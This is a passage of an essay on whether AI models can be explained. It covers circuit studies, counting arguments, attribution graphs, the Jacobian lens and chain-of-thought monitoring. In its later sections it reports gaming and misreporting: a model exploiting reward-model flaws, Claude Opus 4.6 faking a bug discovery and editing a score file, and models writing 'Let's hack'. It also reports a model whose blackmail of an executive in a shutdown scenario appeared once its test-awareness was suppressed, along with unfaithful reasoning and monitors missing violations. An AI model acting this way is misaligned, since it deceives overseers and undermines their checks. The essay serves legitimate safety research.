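Then two papers questioned whether clocks and pizzas were different at all. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. They grouped the units by frequency and studied each group as a whole. In both networks, the groups formed the same flat disc of averaged points, which had been thought to identify a pizza. After training hundreds more networks, they concluded that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice.

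McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) propose in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that all these networks share a strategy resembling the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, if a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Similarly, each group of units narrows the answer to a rough set of candidates, and only the correct answer is in every set.

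Part of this dispute is about how similar two methods must be to count as the same. McCracken and colleagues compare their strategy to a search procedure that programmers can write in several ways. But the disagreement about the disc is factual, and a developer who wanted to alter the clock network would need to know who was right. The circle is the finding that has held up best. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls it a robust regularity across studies of modular addition.

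These papers support the tooling objection unusually well. The files that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded contained the same numbers as in 2023, and people understood them better because they had a new way of looking at them. But the papers also show that an explanation can pass demanding tests and still be wrong about part of the mechanism. Progress was also slow. After more than two years, specialists were still correcting one another about networks that add two numbers. A bank that was losing money would have passed Wiener's deadline long before then.

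Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis took a great deal of manual work and that larger models use more circuits for much harder tasks. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) predicts that exact analysis will be challenging even for other kinds of modular arithmetic, because not all of them have a neat formula to look for. These are present difficulties, and they give no reason to think that larger models are beyond explanation.

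### Why most rules have no short explanation

A simple counting argument proves that some things are, in one sense, beyond explanation. If a lender asks ten yes-or-no questions, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of answers. A lending rule has to accept or refuse each set, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules.

Now suppose that an explanation must be exact and no longer than 100 bits, meaning a string of at most 100 zeros and ones. There are

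1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2¹⁰⁰ = 2¹⁰¹ − 1

such strings, and each can describe at most one rule. So the share of rules with an explanation of this length is below 2¹⁰¹ / 2¹⁰²⁴ = 2⁻⁹²³, which is less than one in 10²⁷⁷.

Inventing a better language would change which rules have short descriptions, but there would still be only 2¹⁰¹ − 1 short descriptions. No tool could find a short account that does not exist, so in this respect the argument does answer the tooling objection.

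A hundred bits is only about a dozen typed characters, and a table of 1,024 yeses and noes would fit on about a page. But with a hundred questions, the table would have more than 10³⁰ entries, and for almost every rule, even the shortest exact description would be too long to fit in all the world's libraries.

Explaining one decision is easier than explaining the whole rule, but not much easier if the rule is random. Suppose the bank wants to tell a refused applicant which of her ten answers were enough to get anyone refused. If it names six, 16 possible applicants share them, including her. The chance that a random rule also refuses the other 15 is 1 in 32,768. There are 210 ways to choose six answers out of ten, so the chance that at least one of them works is at most 210/32,768, or about 0.6 per cent. In more than 99 cases out of 100, the bank would have to list at least seven of her ten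 answers.

The obvious reply is that trained models are not random rules. If a rule were random, no learning program could use its decisions about past applicants to predict its decisions about new ones better than chance. A model that does well on new cases must have captured some regularity, and a regularity can be described much more briefly than a full list of answers. For example, a table of answers for addition on the 113-hour clock takes about 87,000 bits, while the formula "(a + b) mod 113" takes about a dozen characters.

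However, many rules are more complex than modular addition but less complex than a random rule. Whether people repay their loans may depend on thousands of weak influences that interact. A complete description of these might be far shorter than a full table and still be much too long for anyone to read.

Another reply, that a useful explanation may be approximate, is true but does not by itself defeat the counting argument. Suppose an explanation of a ten-question rule only has to be right for 90 per cent of the 1,024 possible applicants. Each description then covers every rule that differs from it on at most 102 applicants, which is fewer than 2⁴⁸⁰ rules. All the descriptions together cover fewer than 2⁵⁸¹ of the 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules, which is still almost none. So approximate explanations are useful only because real models have regularities to approximate.

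The counting argument therefore proves that not every possible rule can have a short description, but it doesn't show whether a particular bank's model has one.

### Yampolskiy on accuracy and comprehension

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, uses a version of the counting argument to make two claims about advanced AI. The first is that for some decisions, no explanation can be both completely accurate and comprehensible. The second is that for some decisions, no human could completely understand any fully accurate explanation. He means superintelligent systems that act in new and unrestricted domains, and he accepts that people can explain simple systems, such as one that plays noughts and crosses.

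His example is a mortgage lender whose network looks at a hundred facts about each applicant. If the lender gives an applicant all hundred facts and all the weights, the explanation is accurate but useless to her. If the lender names only the two most important facts, she can follow the explanation, but it leaves out 98 others that also contributed, and the decision might have been different based on those two alone.

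The short explanation need not be misleading, though. Suppose the network adds up points and refuses anyone below −20. An applicant's two worst facts give her −40, and the other 98 could add at most 15 points in total. She would be refused whatever those 98 were, so the two facts fully explain the refusal, though not her exact score. If the other facts could have added 30 points, the short explanation would be incomplete, and the lender could say so. How much accuracy she has to give up depends on the model and her question, and may be very little.

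Yampolskiy's argument depends largely on his standard of complete accuracy. Most explanations that people give each other fail that standard, including good ones. Lenders are legally required to give the main reasons for a decision, but they don't have to provide a full copy of the model.

He considers limiting an AI to decisions it can explain, but rejects the idea because those decisions would not always be the best ones. However, a hospital might reasonably accept a slightly worse ranking if it could justify that ranking to patients, so the trade-off between the quality of decisions and the ability to explain them is partly a matter of choice.

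To support the second claim, he points out that nobody has ever scored above 250 on an IQ test, and infers that people could not understand any concept that required a higher score. This argument is weak because IQ scores rank people against each other and do not measure how difficult a concept is. People also understand a great deal by dividing the work and writing things down. His argument that a proof can be too long for anyone to survey is stronger. One could turn any network into a list of "if" statements that a person could read one at a time, but the list would be so long that nobody would understand the whole.

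A system can greatly outperform people and still share many of their ideas. AlphaZero taught itself chess and plays far above human level. Nanda and colleagues cite a 2021 study by McGrath and colleagues, who found that AlphaZero learned many human chess concepts between 10,000 and 30,000 steps into its training and later reinvented human opening theory. The finding does not show whether people could learn the ideas AlphaZero has that they lack.

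Yampolskiy's first claim is a result that some conceivable decisions cannot be explained exactly. His second is a conjecture about human minds, and an example of what this discussion calls essential opacity. Neither shows that any existing system is impossible to explain in the detail that a patient, doctor or regulator needs.

### The cost of finding and checking a circuit

Even if a short explanation exists, finding it may take too long. Researchers looking for a circuit, the part of a network that carries out some task, can't test every possible group of units. A layer of 512 units has 2⁵¹² such groups, more than 10¹⁵⁴, which is too many for any computer to try. Nanda and colleagues didn't have to, because they could use the waves to work out where to look. A network without such an obvious pattern might offer no shortcut.

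Checking a proposed circuit can also take a lot of computation, as a small construction shows. If units x and y can only be 0 or 1, and g replaces negative numbers with zero as before, then g(x + y − 1) equals 1 only if x and y are both 1, and g(1 − x) turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1. These are the logical operations "and" and "not". Every logical formula can be built from them, so a network can compute any logical formula.

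Suppose a network computes a long formula from a hundred yes-or-no answers and flags an applicant if the result is 1. An investigator who has never seen it flag anyone proposes a very simple explanation, that it always outputs 0. To be certain, she has to show that no combination of answers produces a 1. Trying them all would mean running the network more than 10³⁰ times. Finding out whether any combination works is known as the satisfiability problem. Nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly, and most computer scientists believe there is none.

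This difficulty applies to the worst case. A computer with unlimited time could always find the answer, and the networks people actually train may not be among the hard cases. Programs routinely solve large satisfiability problems from engineering because those problems have structure the programs can exploit. The investigator can also accept some uncertainty and test a large sample, although a sample could easily miss a flag that very few combinations trigger.

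Yip and colleagues measure understanding by how much computation it takes to check what a network does. Someone who knows nothing about how a network's middle layer works can verify what it does only by running it on every input. For the 59-hour clock, this means 3,481 runs, each using all the layer's weights. Once the researchers knew that the layer estimates an area, they could bound its error with roughly one pass through the weights and a little extra work for each input. Finding the explanation took a lot of effort, but later checks needed much less computation. This counts in favour of the tooling objection, because the saving came from a better idea about the network and not from a faster computer.

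### Müller's deep opacity

Müller (2025) claims in *Deep opacity in AI* that some opacity is permanent. He distinguishes three kinds of opacity. Opacity is shallow if the institution could find out the reasons for a decision but the person affected is not told them. It is standard if the experts don't know the reasons either, and deep if even experts could not remove it.

His argument for the third kind concerns privacy. Before people share their data, they may want to know what somebody could learn from it, but Müller argues that nobody can tell them. An expert can say what a given method reveals about a given dataset, but not what a future method might reveal, or what someone might learn by combining the data with another set. Organisations have released records they believed to be anonymous, and others have then found clever ways to identify the people in them. Nationality might reveal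 little about most people in a dataset, for example, but it could identify someone who is the only person of their nationality in it.

If he is right, new tools make this kind of opacity worse. Each one adds to what strangers might extract from old data, so any assurance a bank gives becomes less reliable over time.

But Müller's conclusion, like Vinge's, is about the future, and inventing a new method will not change the causes of a past refusal. The conclusion would hold even for a spreadsheet with no AI, so it does not show that any decision is impossible to explain.

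With some data, an expert can give a guarantee that covers even future methods of analysis, and Müller himself recommends a technique that makes this possible. Suppose a survey asks people whether they have ever defaulted on a loan. Each person secretly tosses a coin. After heads they answer truthfully, and after tails they toss again and say yes or no according to the second coin. If 35 per cent say yes, the researchers can work out that about 20 per cent have defaulted, since ½ × 20 + ¼ × 100 = 35. But someone who has defaulted says yes three times in four, and someone who hasn't says yes one time in four, so a person's answer can never change the odds that they defaulted by more than a factor of three, whatever method anyone uses to analyse it. The coin tosses do make the data less precise.

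### Full access to training

The designers of a network can watch it learn, because they have the program, the data, the starting values and every intermediate state. In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) argue that this access does not make the learning understandable. They distinguish prediction opacity, which is ignorance of what a trained network has learned from the world, from learning opacity, which is ignorance of how its weights develop during training.

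Someone can know a process completely and still be unable to predict what it will do. A well-known example starts with a number x between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replaces it with 4x(1 − x). After ten steps, a starting value of 0.51 leads to about 0.530, while 0.52 leads to about 0.996. Nothing in the formula is hidden, but few people could guess either result without doing the sums.

Stein and Raidl find three similar features in training. The first is sensitivity to the starting point. In an experiment they cite, a network learned its task when the designers drew its initial weights in one way and failed when they drew them in another. The second is feedback. Each step changes a weight by an amount that depends on all the other weights, which are changing too, so it is hard to single out one cause. The third is sensitivity to the data and its order. In a study by Koh and Liang, an imperceptible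 change to a single training image altered a network's answers on 16 of 30 test images.

They conclude that learning opacity comes from the structure of machine learning itself, not from a lack of access or human cognitive limits. Because training would work differently without that structure, they think some of the opacity "may be irreducible". But they allow that training might still be understood in broader terms than the movement of individual weights, as ecologists describe whole populations of predators and prey without following every animal.

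Researchers have already had some success with this. Stein and Raidl explain that poor starting values can push many units into a range where they barely respond to changes, so that their weights hardly move and learning stalls. Designers can use this explanation to choose better values. Stein and Raidl also list grokking among the surprising things that networks do in training, and Nanda and colleagues have explained much of it. They tracked how well the network would do with only its five frequencies, and how well without them. They found that the network had been building its circular method gradually from about round 1,400 to round 9,400, while its results on new pairs stayed poor. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as the network shed what it had memorised.

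Stein and Raidl have described a serious present difficulty and given reasons to expect some of it to last, but they have not proved that it must. Their argument also has limited consequences for the refused applicant, because a bank could explain a refusal without knowing how its model acquired its weights. Nanda and colleagues likewise worked out most of how their network adds by examining the finished weights, and only then used that knowledge to study the training.

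Developers are worse off, because they need to know what a change in training will do before they make it. The measures that explained grokking would not have helped them much. Nanda and colleagues could define these measures only after they knew which five frequencies the network would end up using, and they had no general way to predict when the sudden improvement would come.

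## How much of a large model's behaviour can be explained today?

Nobody has explained a large language model as thoroughly as Nanda and colleagues explained their small network for clock arithmetic. Researchers can explain some of the steps behind some of a large model's outputs. How many they can explain, and how reliably, matters to anyone who thinks better tools will prevent a general loss of understanding.

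A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces one token at a time. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, called activations, which every layer uses and adds to. Part of each layer processes each token separately, using units like those in a simple network. Another part, called attention, brings in information from earlier tokens.

### Finding features

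*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of a commercial model's workings. It examines Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, using a method that *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes.

The model's own units are hard to interpret because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. This is probably because models represent more concepts than they have units, and so spread each concept over many units. The researchers therefore trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the units using parts called features, which are easier to interpret.

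If x is the list of activations arriving at layer ℓ, the features in that layer have the activity

a(ℓ) = g(E(ℓ) · x(ℓ)),

where E is a table of learned weights and g sets every value below a threshold to zero. The transcoder then tries to reproduce the output y of the original units from the features found so far:

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) · a(1) + D(2→ℓ) · a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) · a(ℓ).

The D's are also learned weights. A feature in the third layer can therefore contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. Training penalises differences between ŷ and y, and also too much feature activity. Because of the second penalty, only around a hundred features are active at each token, although the largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million.

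Researchers label a transcoder's features by looking at passages in which each feature is active and choosing a label that seems to fit, such as "Texas". The label can be too broad. One "Texas" feature in the example below responds to text about the state's law and government in particular.

### From Dallas to Austin

When Haiku has to complete the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it answers "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. To find out, the researchers built an attribution graph, a diagram of how the active features influenced each other and the answer:

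1. They ran the model on the sentence and recorded which features were active.
2. They added "error nodes" to make up for whatever the transcoder had failed to reproduce, and held the attention patterns fixed. With these corrections, the stand-in gives exactly the same output as the original model for this one sentence.
3. They calculated how much each active feature contributed to each later one. The contribution of feature s to feature t is the activity of s multiplied by the weight of the connection between them.
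4. They removed the features and connections that had little effect on the answer. This typically leaves a tenth as many nodes and loses about 20 per cent of the behaviour explained.
5. They grouped the remaining features with similar meanings by hand.

The contributions in the third step add up. In an example with invented numbers, the "Texas" feature contributes 6 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", the "say a capital" feature contributes 3, and another feature contributes −1. The total is 8, so the "Austin" feature becomes active if its threshold is below 8.

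In the finished graph, "Dallas" activates "Texas", and the word "capital" activates "say a capital". Together, "Texas" and "say a capital" promote "Austin". "Dallas" also connects directly to "Austin", so the model seems to use the two-step route and the shortcut at the same time.

The graph describes the stand-in, which might reach the same answer in a different way from the original model. Their matching outputs are not evidence against this, because the error nodes guarantee the match. So Lindsey and colleagues also changed activations in the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. Then they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features taken from a similar sentence about Oakland,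 and the model answered "Sacramento".

Some agreement between such experiments and the graph is automatic, because the researchers hold the earlier layers at values that follow from the graph. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answer. The change to "Sacramento" is good evidence that the model uses an intermediate step about the state, which a developer could also alter.

### A quarter of the prompts

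Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the prompts and judged for themselves what was satisfying, and they say the figure is hard to quantify precisely. They also write that even in the successful cases they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved, so the estimate doesn't mean that they can explain a quarter of what the model does.

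Ameisen and colleagues give more formal measurements, mostly for a small 18-layer model. When they replaced its units with features and left out the error nodes, the most likely next token stayed the same in 50 per cent of test cases. The test used only tokens that the original model had predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence, which excluded the easiest ones. When they made the same changes to the original model and to the corrected stand-in, the effects were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

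Making a graph easier to read also makes it less complete. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, where 1 means it accounts for all the important influences. The score fell to 0.70 when the graph was cut to 55 nodes, and to 0.58 at 27 nodes. This is the conflict between accuracy and comprehensibility that Yampolskiy described, though here people can choose how much of each they want.

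Even the largest graph leaves out some important parts of the computation. Because the method holds attention fixed, it can't explain why the model attended to one part of the text and not another. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced its answer, B, to a feature marking B as the correct option, but didn't show how the model had recognised that 1945 was right.

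The error nodes are another gap. In one test, Haiku refused a request, written with scrambled letters, for a program to steal passwords. Almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal to its origin. They think the transcoder did badly because the text was so unlike ordinary prompts. Attacks and rare emergencies are often unlike ordinary prompts too, so this is a serious weakness for oversight.

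The graphs also leave out inactive features, though a behaviour may depend on a feature having been switched off. For example, Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, which are active by default but suppressed by a familiar name. If the model then invents an answer, people need to know why those features were inactive. And many features are too specific to be useful. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completed with the word "during" and found no feature active in all of them.

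When researchers don't find something, they often can't tell whether it is absent. Lindsey and colleagues discovered that Haiku sometimes chooses a rhyming word before it starts the line that ends with it. They found planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, either the model had not planned ahead or the transcoder had no feature for the word. The second is plausible because transcoders probably find only a small share of a model's concepts. Amodei reports that Anthropic had identified over 30 million features in an earlier model, Claude 3 Sonnet, but thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. On those figures, the researchers had found at most about 3 per cent.

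### Words a model is ready to use

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), published by Anthropic's researchers in July 2026, introduces a simpler method called the Jacobian lens. The researchers use it to look for the words that a model's activations make it more likely to produce, now or later, without trying to reconstruct a circuit.

For each layer, they calculate how a small change in the activations h would change the activations in the final layer, for the current token and all later ones. They average the result over a thousand texts:

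J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(ℓ).

Averaging removes effects peculiar to one text. To read a particular activation, the method multiplies it by J(ℓ) and converts the result into a ranked list of tokens, the same way the model converts its final layer.

They tested the lens mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one example, the model had to complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the list for the middle layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the activation pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

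They repeated this with 50 questions that required an unstated intermediate step. The exchange produced the expected new answer in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In a broader test, they exchanged countries, months, animals and numbers in 16 kinds of question. This worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the change, with the best results for countries and poor results for numbers. These figures measure how often researchers could control an answer by changing a step they already knew to look for, not the share of the model's behaviour that the lens explains.

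The patterns for these words account for at most 10 per cent of the variation in the model's activations, but a small part of the activations can have a large effect on the model's answers. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues identified the pattern for the intermediate step without using the lens, then split it in two. The part that the lens could read made up only about 10 to 15 per cent of the pattern's variation, yet changing it altered the answer as expected in 61 per cent of 90 questions. Changing the rest of the pattern did so in 28 per cent, and in only 6 per cent when the researchers prevented that change from affecting the readable part.

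The readable part matters less for other tasks. When Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, "Spanish" appeared in the lens's lists whatever the task. Replacing it with "French" made the model name Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language. But when the model had to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish despite the replacement.

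The lists can also omit information the model is using. When the model continued a text with lines of equal length, it broke its lines at about the right place, so it must have been tracking their length. Yet numbers appeared in the lists only when the researchers asked about the length.

Suppose a bank used such a model to assess loan applications, and the word "foreign" appeared in the list when the model refused a woman a loan. To establish that her birthplace had counted against her, the bank would have to change the activation and see whether the decision changed. If the word did not appear, her birthplace might still have mattered. The lens also reads only single tokens and doesn't show how they are related. She could not tell from a list containing "debt", "husband" and "refuse" whether the model had counted her husband's debts as her own.

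People outside Anthropic can try the method on models whose parameters are public. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, replicated some of the findings on one such model, according to the introduction to Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. *J-Space*, an explanatory article on Hugging Face, also reproduces a small example. These replications make it less likely that the lens works only because of something specific to Claude.

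### Turning activations into sentences

A list of words still needs someone to interpret it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) introduced a method that describes activations in ordinary prose. One part of the system writes the description, and another part tries to rebuild the activation from it. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the more information the description must have carried. The system can learn without examples of correct descriptions, which is useful because none are available.

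The result is easier to read than an attribution graph. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents this as an advantage over the company's earlier tools, whose outputs need interpreting. But a readable description may be wrong. Suppose the system describes an activation as "a borrower with a low income who was born abroad". If the activation contains nothing about the borrower's birthplace, that detail is invented, but the low income alone may be enough to rebuild most of the activation. Gurnee and colleagues warn that methods that produce free text carry an additional risk of such inventions.

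To test the method, the researchers had AI agents find out what was wrong with a model that had been deliberately trained to misbehave. According to a LessWrong post that shares the paper's title, agents with access to the descriptions did better than those using other methods, and could succeed even without seeing the data that had made the model misbehave.

This shows that the descriptions are useful as clues, but not how often they are true. An investigator can follow up ten clues, discard seven and still find the problem. Someone refused a loan would get only one description and might be unable to check it. A method could therefore help find faults in a model long before it is reliable enough to explain decisions to the people they affect.

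### Checking a model before release

Developers most want to find problems that are hidden from view in a model's answers. Researchers practise on models that they have trained to have a known hidden fault. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model trained to exploit flaws in the scoring programs that developers use during training. One flaw was that recipes containing chocolate received higher scores, and the model recommended chocolate as the best ingredient for soup. Features related to the flaws were active whenever the model was acting as an assistant, whatever the topic. The model also tended to add an unwanted rhyme after a poem, and suppressing these features reduced the probability that it would do so from about 48 per cent to 12 per cent.

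Gurnee and colleagues applied their lens to a model of the same kind and found "reward" and "bias" in the lists even for neutral prompts such as a multiplication problem. Neither word ever appeared for a comparison model without the hidden aim. But the researchers knew which two words to count, and an auditor who did not know about the aim would have had to notice them among ordinary words such as "chat" and "assistant".

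Researchers have also used the lens to question a reassuring test result. In an invented scenario, Sonnet 4.5 acted as an email assistant and learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. It did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 trials. But words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lists, and in 71 per cent of the trials the model wrote that the situation was a test. When the researchers removed the patterns for these and similar words, that share fell to 3 per cent, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 trials, or 7 per cent. So its good behaviour depended partly on recognising the test. Removing the patterns may have disturbed the model in other ways too, so 7 per cent is not an estimate of how often it would blackmail a real executive.

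Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 provides further examples. In one, the model was asked to find a fault in some software, failed, and decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. Gurnee and colleagues found "panic" in the lens's list at the point where the model changed course, and "fake" before it had written anything about deception. In another, the model was asked to improve a system's performance and edited the file of scores instead. In both cases, anyone who read the full record could have seen what the model did. The lens added evidence about the model's intentions, and could help readers find the right page of a long record. According to Noqta's *Anthropic Translates Claude's Thoughts Into Plain English With Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic also used natural language autoencoders in the audit, and found cases where the model had recognised a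 test without mentioning it.

These are individual findings, without a rate of missed problems or false alarms, and they do not show that interpretability changed the decision to release the model. Amodei expects tests of this kind to become a key part of how Anthropic decides on its most capable models. For that, the company would have to decide beforehand which results would stop a release. Otherwise it could note a worrying list of words and release the model anyway.

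### How much understanding should researchers aim for?

Researchers could aim to explain everything a model does. Lindsey and colleagues say they aim to "reverse engineer how these models work on the inside". A more pragmatic aim is to find methods that help with a particular problem, such as detecting deception, even if most of the model remains opaque.

The main argument for the ambitious aim is that partial methods are bad at showing that a problem is absent. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a dangerous hidden tendency, and a method would detect it with probability d and never raises a false alarm. If the method finds nothing, the remaining chance of danger is

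0.1 × (1 − d) / (0.1 × (1 − d) + 0.9).

If d is 25 per cent, the chance falls only from 10 per cent to about 7.7 per cent. If d is 90 per cent, it falls to about 1.1 per cent. Lindsey and colleagues say there is a very significant likelihood that their own method would miss the important computation, so finding nothing should change people's minds only a little. Developers also don't know d. They can measure how often a method finds faults they have planted, but a tendency that arises by accident may be harder to find.

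Someone with the pragmatic aim can reply that a method may be worth using even if it misses a lot. The Jacobian lens needs only one multiplication by a table of numbers for each layer, so a company could run it on many conversations. Suppose 100 conversations in a million contain a serious problem, and the lens flags 60 of them along with 1 per cent of the rest. Staff would have to read about 10,060 conversations instead of a million, and would find 60 problems they might otherwise have missed. They could look for the other 40 problems by other means.

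Using several partial methods helps most if they fail in different cases. Two methods that each miss half of all problems might together miss only a quarter. But Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a bad habit could become so well practised that it no longer involves the activations the lens can read. A second method that reads the same activations will probably miss the habit too.

A more sceptical view is that tracing mechanisms is the wrong approach for systems this complicated. Lindsey and colleagues offer some support for this view. They found that a faithful description of the model's mechanisms apparently needs an "overwhelmingly large causal graph", even for fairly simple prompts. Some rules have no short description, as the counting argument showed, and perhaps large language models are like that. A sceptic might conclude that researchers should study these models in broader terms,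 as Stein and Raidl suggest for training.

But research on activations can also succeed without including every detail. The Jacobian lens leaves out nearly all the details of how one layer affects the next, yet researchers used it to find a step they could change with a predictable result. The graphs may also be large partly because of the current choice of features. The network that did clock arithmetic looked like hundreds of separate units until Nanda and colleagues noticed the waves. Nobody has found a comparably simple pattern for a whole language model, and the earlier success doesn't show that one exists.

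Which aim is better depends partly on who needs the understanding. A developer who wants to fix a known fault can use a partial explanation, because she can make a change and see whether the fault disappears. A regulator who must certify that a model has no tendency to deceive people needs something much closer to a complete account, or good reason to believe the missing parts don't matter.

### Will the tools be ready by 2027?

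Anthropic could test whether it has met its goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. One group could plant a wide variety of faults in several models, and a second group, not told what the faults were, could try to find them. The researchers would then report what share of the faults the second group found and how often it reported faults in healthy models. Amodei describes an early exercise of this kind, in which several teams investigated a model with one planted fault. More than one team found it, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools. Because the exercise involved only one fault, it provides little evidence about whether researchers can detect most problems.

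The later results don't supply the missing figure. The researchers' estimate of a quarter is how often a graph was satisfying, and the 70 per cent for Sonnet 4.5 is how often they could alter an answer. Because these measure different things, they don't show that coverage rose from 25 to 70 per cent in sixteen months. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues would not claim that their lens was enough to monitor a model's aims. So as of October 2026 the evidence falls well short of the goal. The company has less than three months left if "by 2027" means the start of the year, and a little under fifteen if it means the end.

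The lens worked at least as well on Opus 4.5 as on the smaller Haiku 4.5, so more capable models are not necessarily harder to read in every respect. But the computations people can trace are still very short. One of the longest examples in the July paper is the calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, for which the lens showed Opus 4.5 reaching 21, then 42, then 49. None of these methods comes close to explaining the activations behind Claude's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Such an explanation may not be necessary, because models write down much of their reasoning on long tasks. People can rely on that reasoning only if it stays readable and describes what the model is really doing.

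## Is unreadable reasoning a line that should not be crossed?

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which can do more reasoning than earlier models without writing anything down. Some researchers argued that no company should take such a step. Their dispute with OpenAI is the clearest current test of the threshold claim, because it concerns one recent change and researchers took measurements before and after it.

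### Why hard problems need written steps

A model's chain of thought is the text it writes for itself on the way to an answer or action. In 2025 about forty researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations wrote a joint paper on what people can learn from it, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al.). The paper explains that information in a transformer moves only from lower layers to higher ones. A calculation in which each step needs the result of the last can therefore run out of layers. To continue, the model has to write a token, which it then reads back in at the bottom layer.

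If each layer performs one step, a calculation of S steps takes a model with L layers at least S/L passes, with one token written between passes. A 1,000-step calculation in a 100-layer model therefore takes at least ten passes, with nine tokens between them. Real models write far more tokens than this minimum, partly because each token carries so little information. Choosing one token out of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits, while the activations that produce it consist of thousands of numbers.

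So on hard enough problems, some of the reasoning has to appear in the text. Models learn to write from human text, and people can normally follow what they write, though a model could use words in some private way. On easier problems, models often write out their reasoning even though they don't need to. Korbak and colleagues call these two cases necessity and propensity. When a model writes out its reasoning only by propensity, the text may still reveal misbehaviour, but finding none is weak evidence of safety, because the model could have misbehaved without writing about it.

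The distinction matters for oversight because the worst things a model might do, such as secretly sabotaging its developers' work, probably require a lot of planning. If the model has to do that planning in text, a monitor (usually another AI model) can look for it there and flag suspicious passages. The joint paper acknowledges gaps in this argument. A model might write down only the innocent part of its reasoning, and some harmful actions need hardly any reasoning, especially once people trust models with important decisions. For example, a lending model could mark down every foreign-born applicant without needing to mention where they were born.

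Still, models' written reasoning has already been useful. Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" when they misbehaved. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, much of what people know about the July attack on Hugging Face comes from what the agents wrote for themselves. Davies and Bearman (2026) report in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that OpenAI was not running its chain-of-thought monitor on those agents, and has said that the monitor would probably have caught them.

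### Text that leaves out the real reason

In April 2025 researchers at Anthropic tested whether models mention what influenced their answers. They added hints to test questions and looked at the cases where a hint had changed the answer. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). When the researchers rewarded the models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to, the models often wrote false arguments for those answers. A bank that used text like this to explain a refusal would give the applicant a fluent account that left out the deciding factor.

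The figures may understate how faithful the written reasoning is. Exame also describes a 2026 paper by Zaman and Srivastava, who found that a hint can shape the written steps even if the model never mentions it. For some models, more than half of the explanations judged unfaithful for not mentioning the hint passed other tests of faithfulness.

Reading the text can also make a monitor worse. Exame reports a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra looked for rule violations in records of GPT-6 Astra's actions. It missed 19 per cent of the records with violations when it saw only the actions, and 51 per cent when it could also read the full chain of thought. OpenAI's account of the test doesn't give the number of records or explain the result. The monitor may have accepted the other model's justifications, or the two closely related models may tend to miss the same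 violations. In other tests the text has helped, and OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* claims that monitoring it can be "far more effective" than watching actions and outputs alone. A company that relies on written reasoning therefore has to find out whether that reasoning helps its particular monitor.

### Measuring what people can read

Nobody can directly measure how faithful a chain of thought is, because that would require knowing already how the model reached its answer. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, measure two simpler properties. Legibility is whether a person can follow the text. Coverage, in their sense, is whether the text contains all the reasoning a reader would need to arrive at the same output. (For explanations in general, coverage means the share of a system's decisions or computation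 that they account for.)

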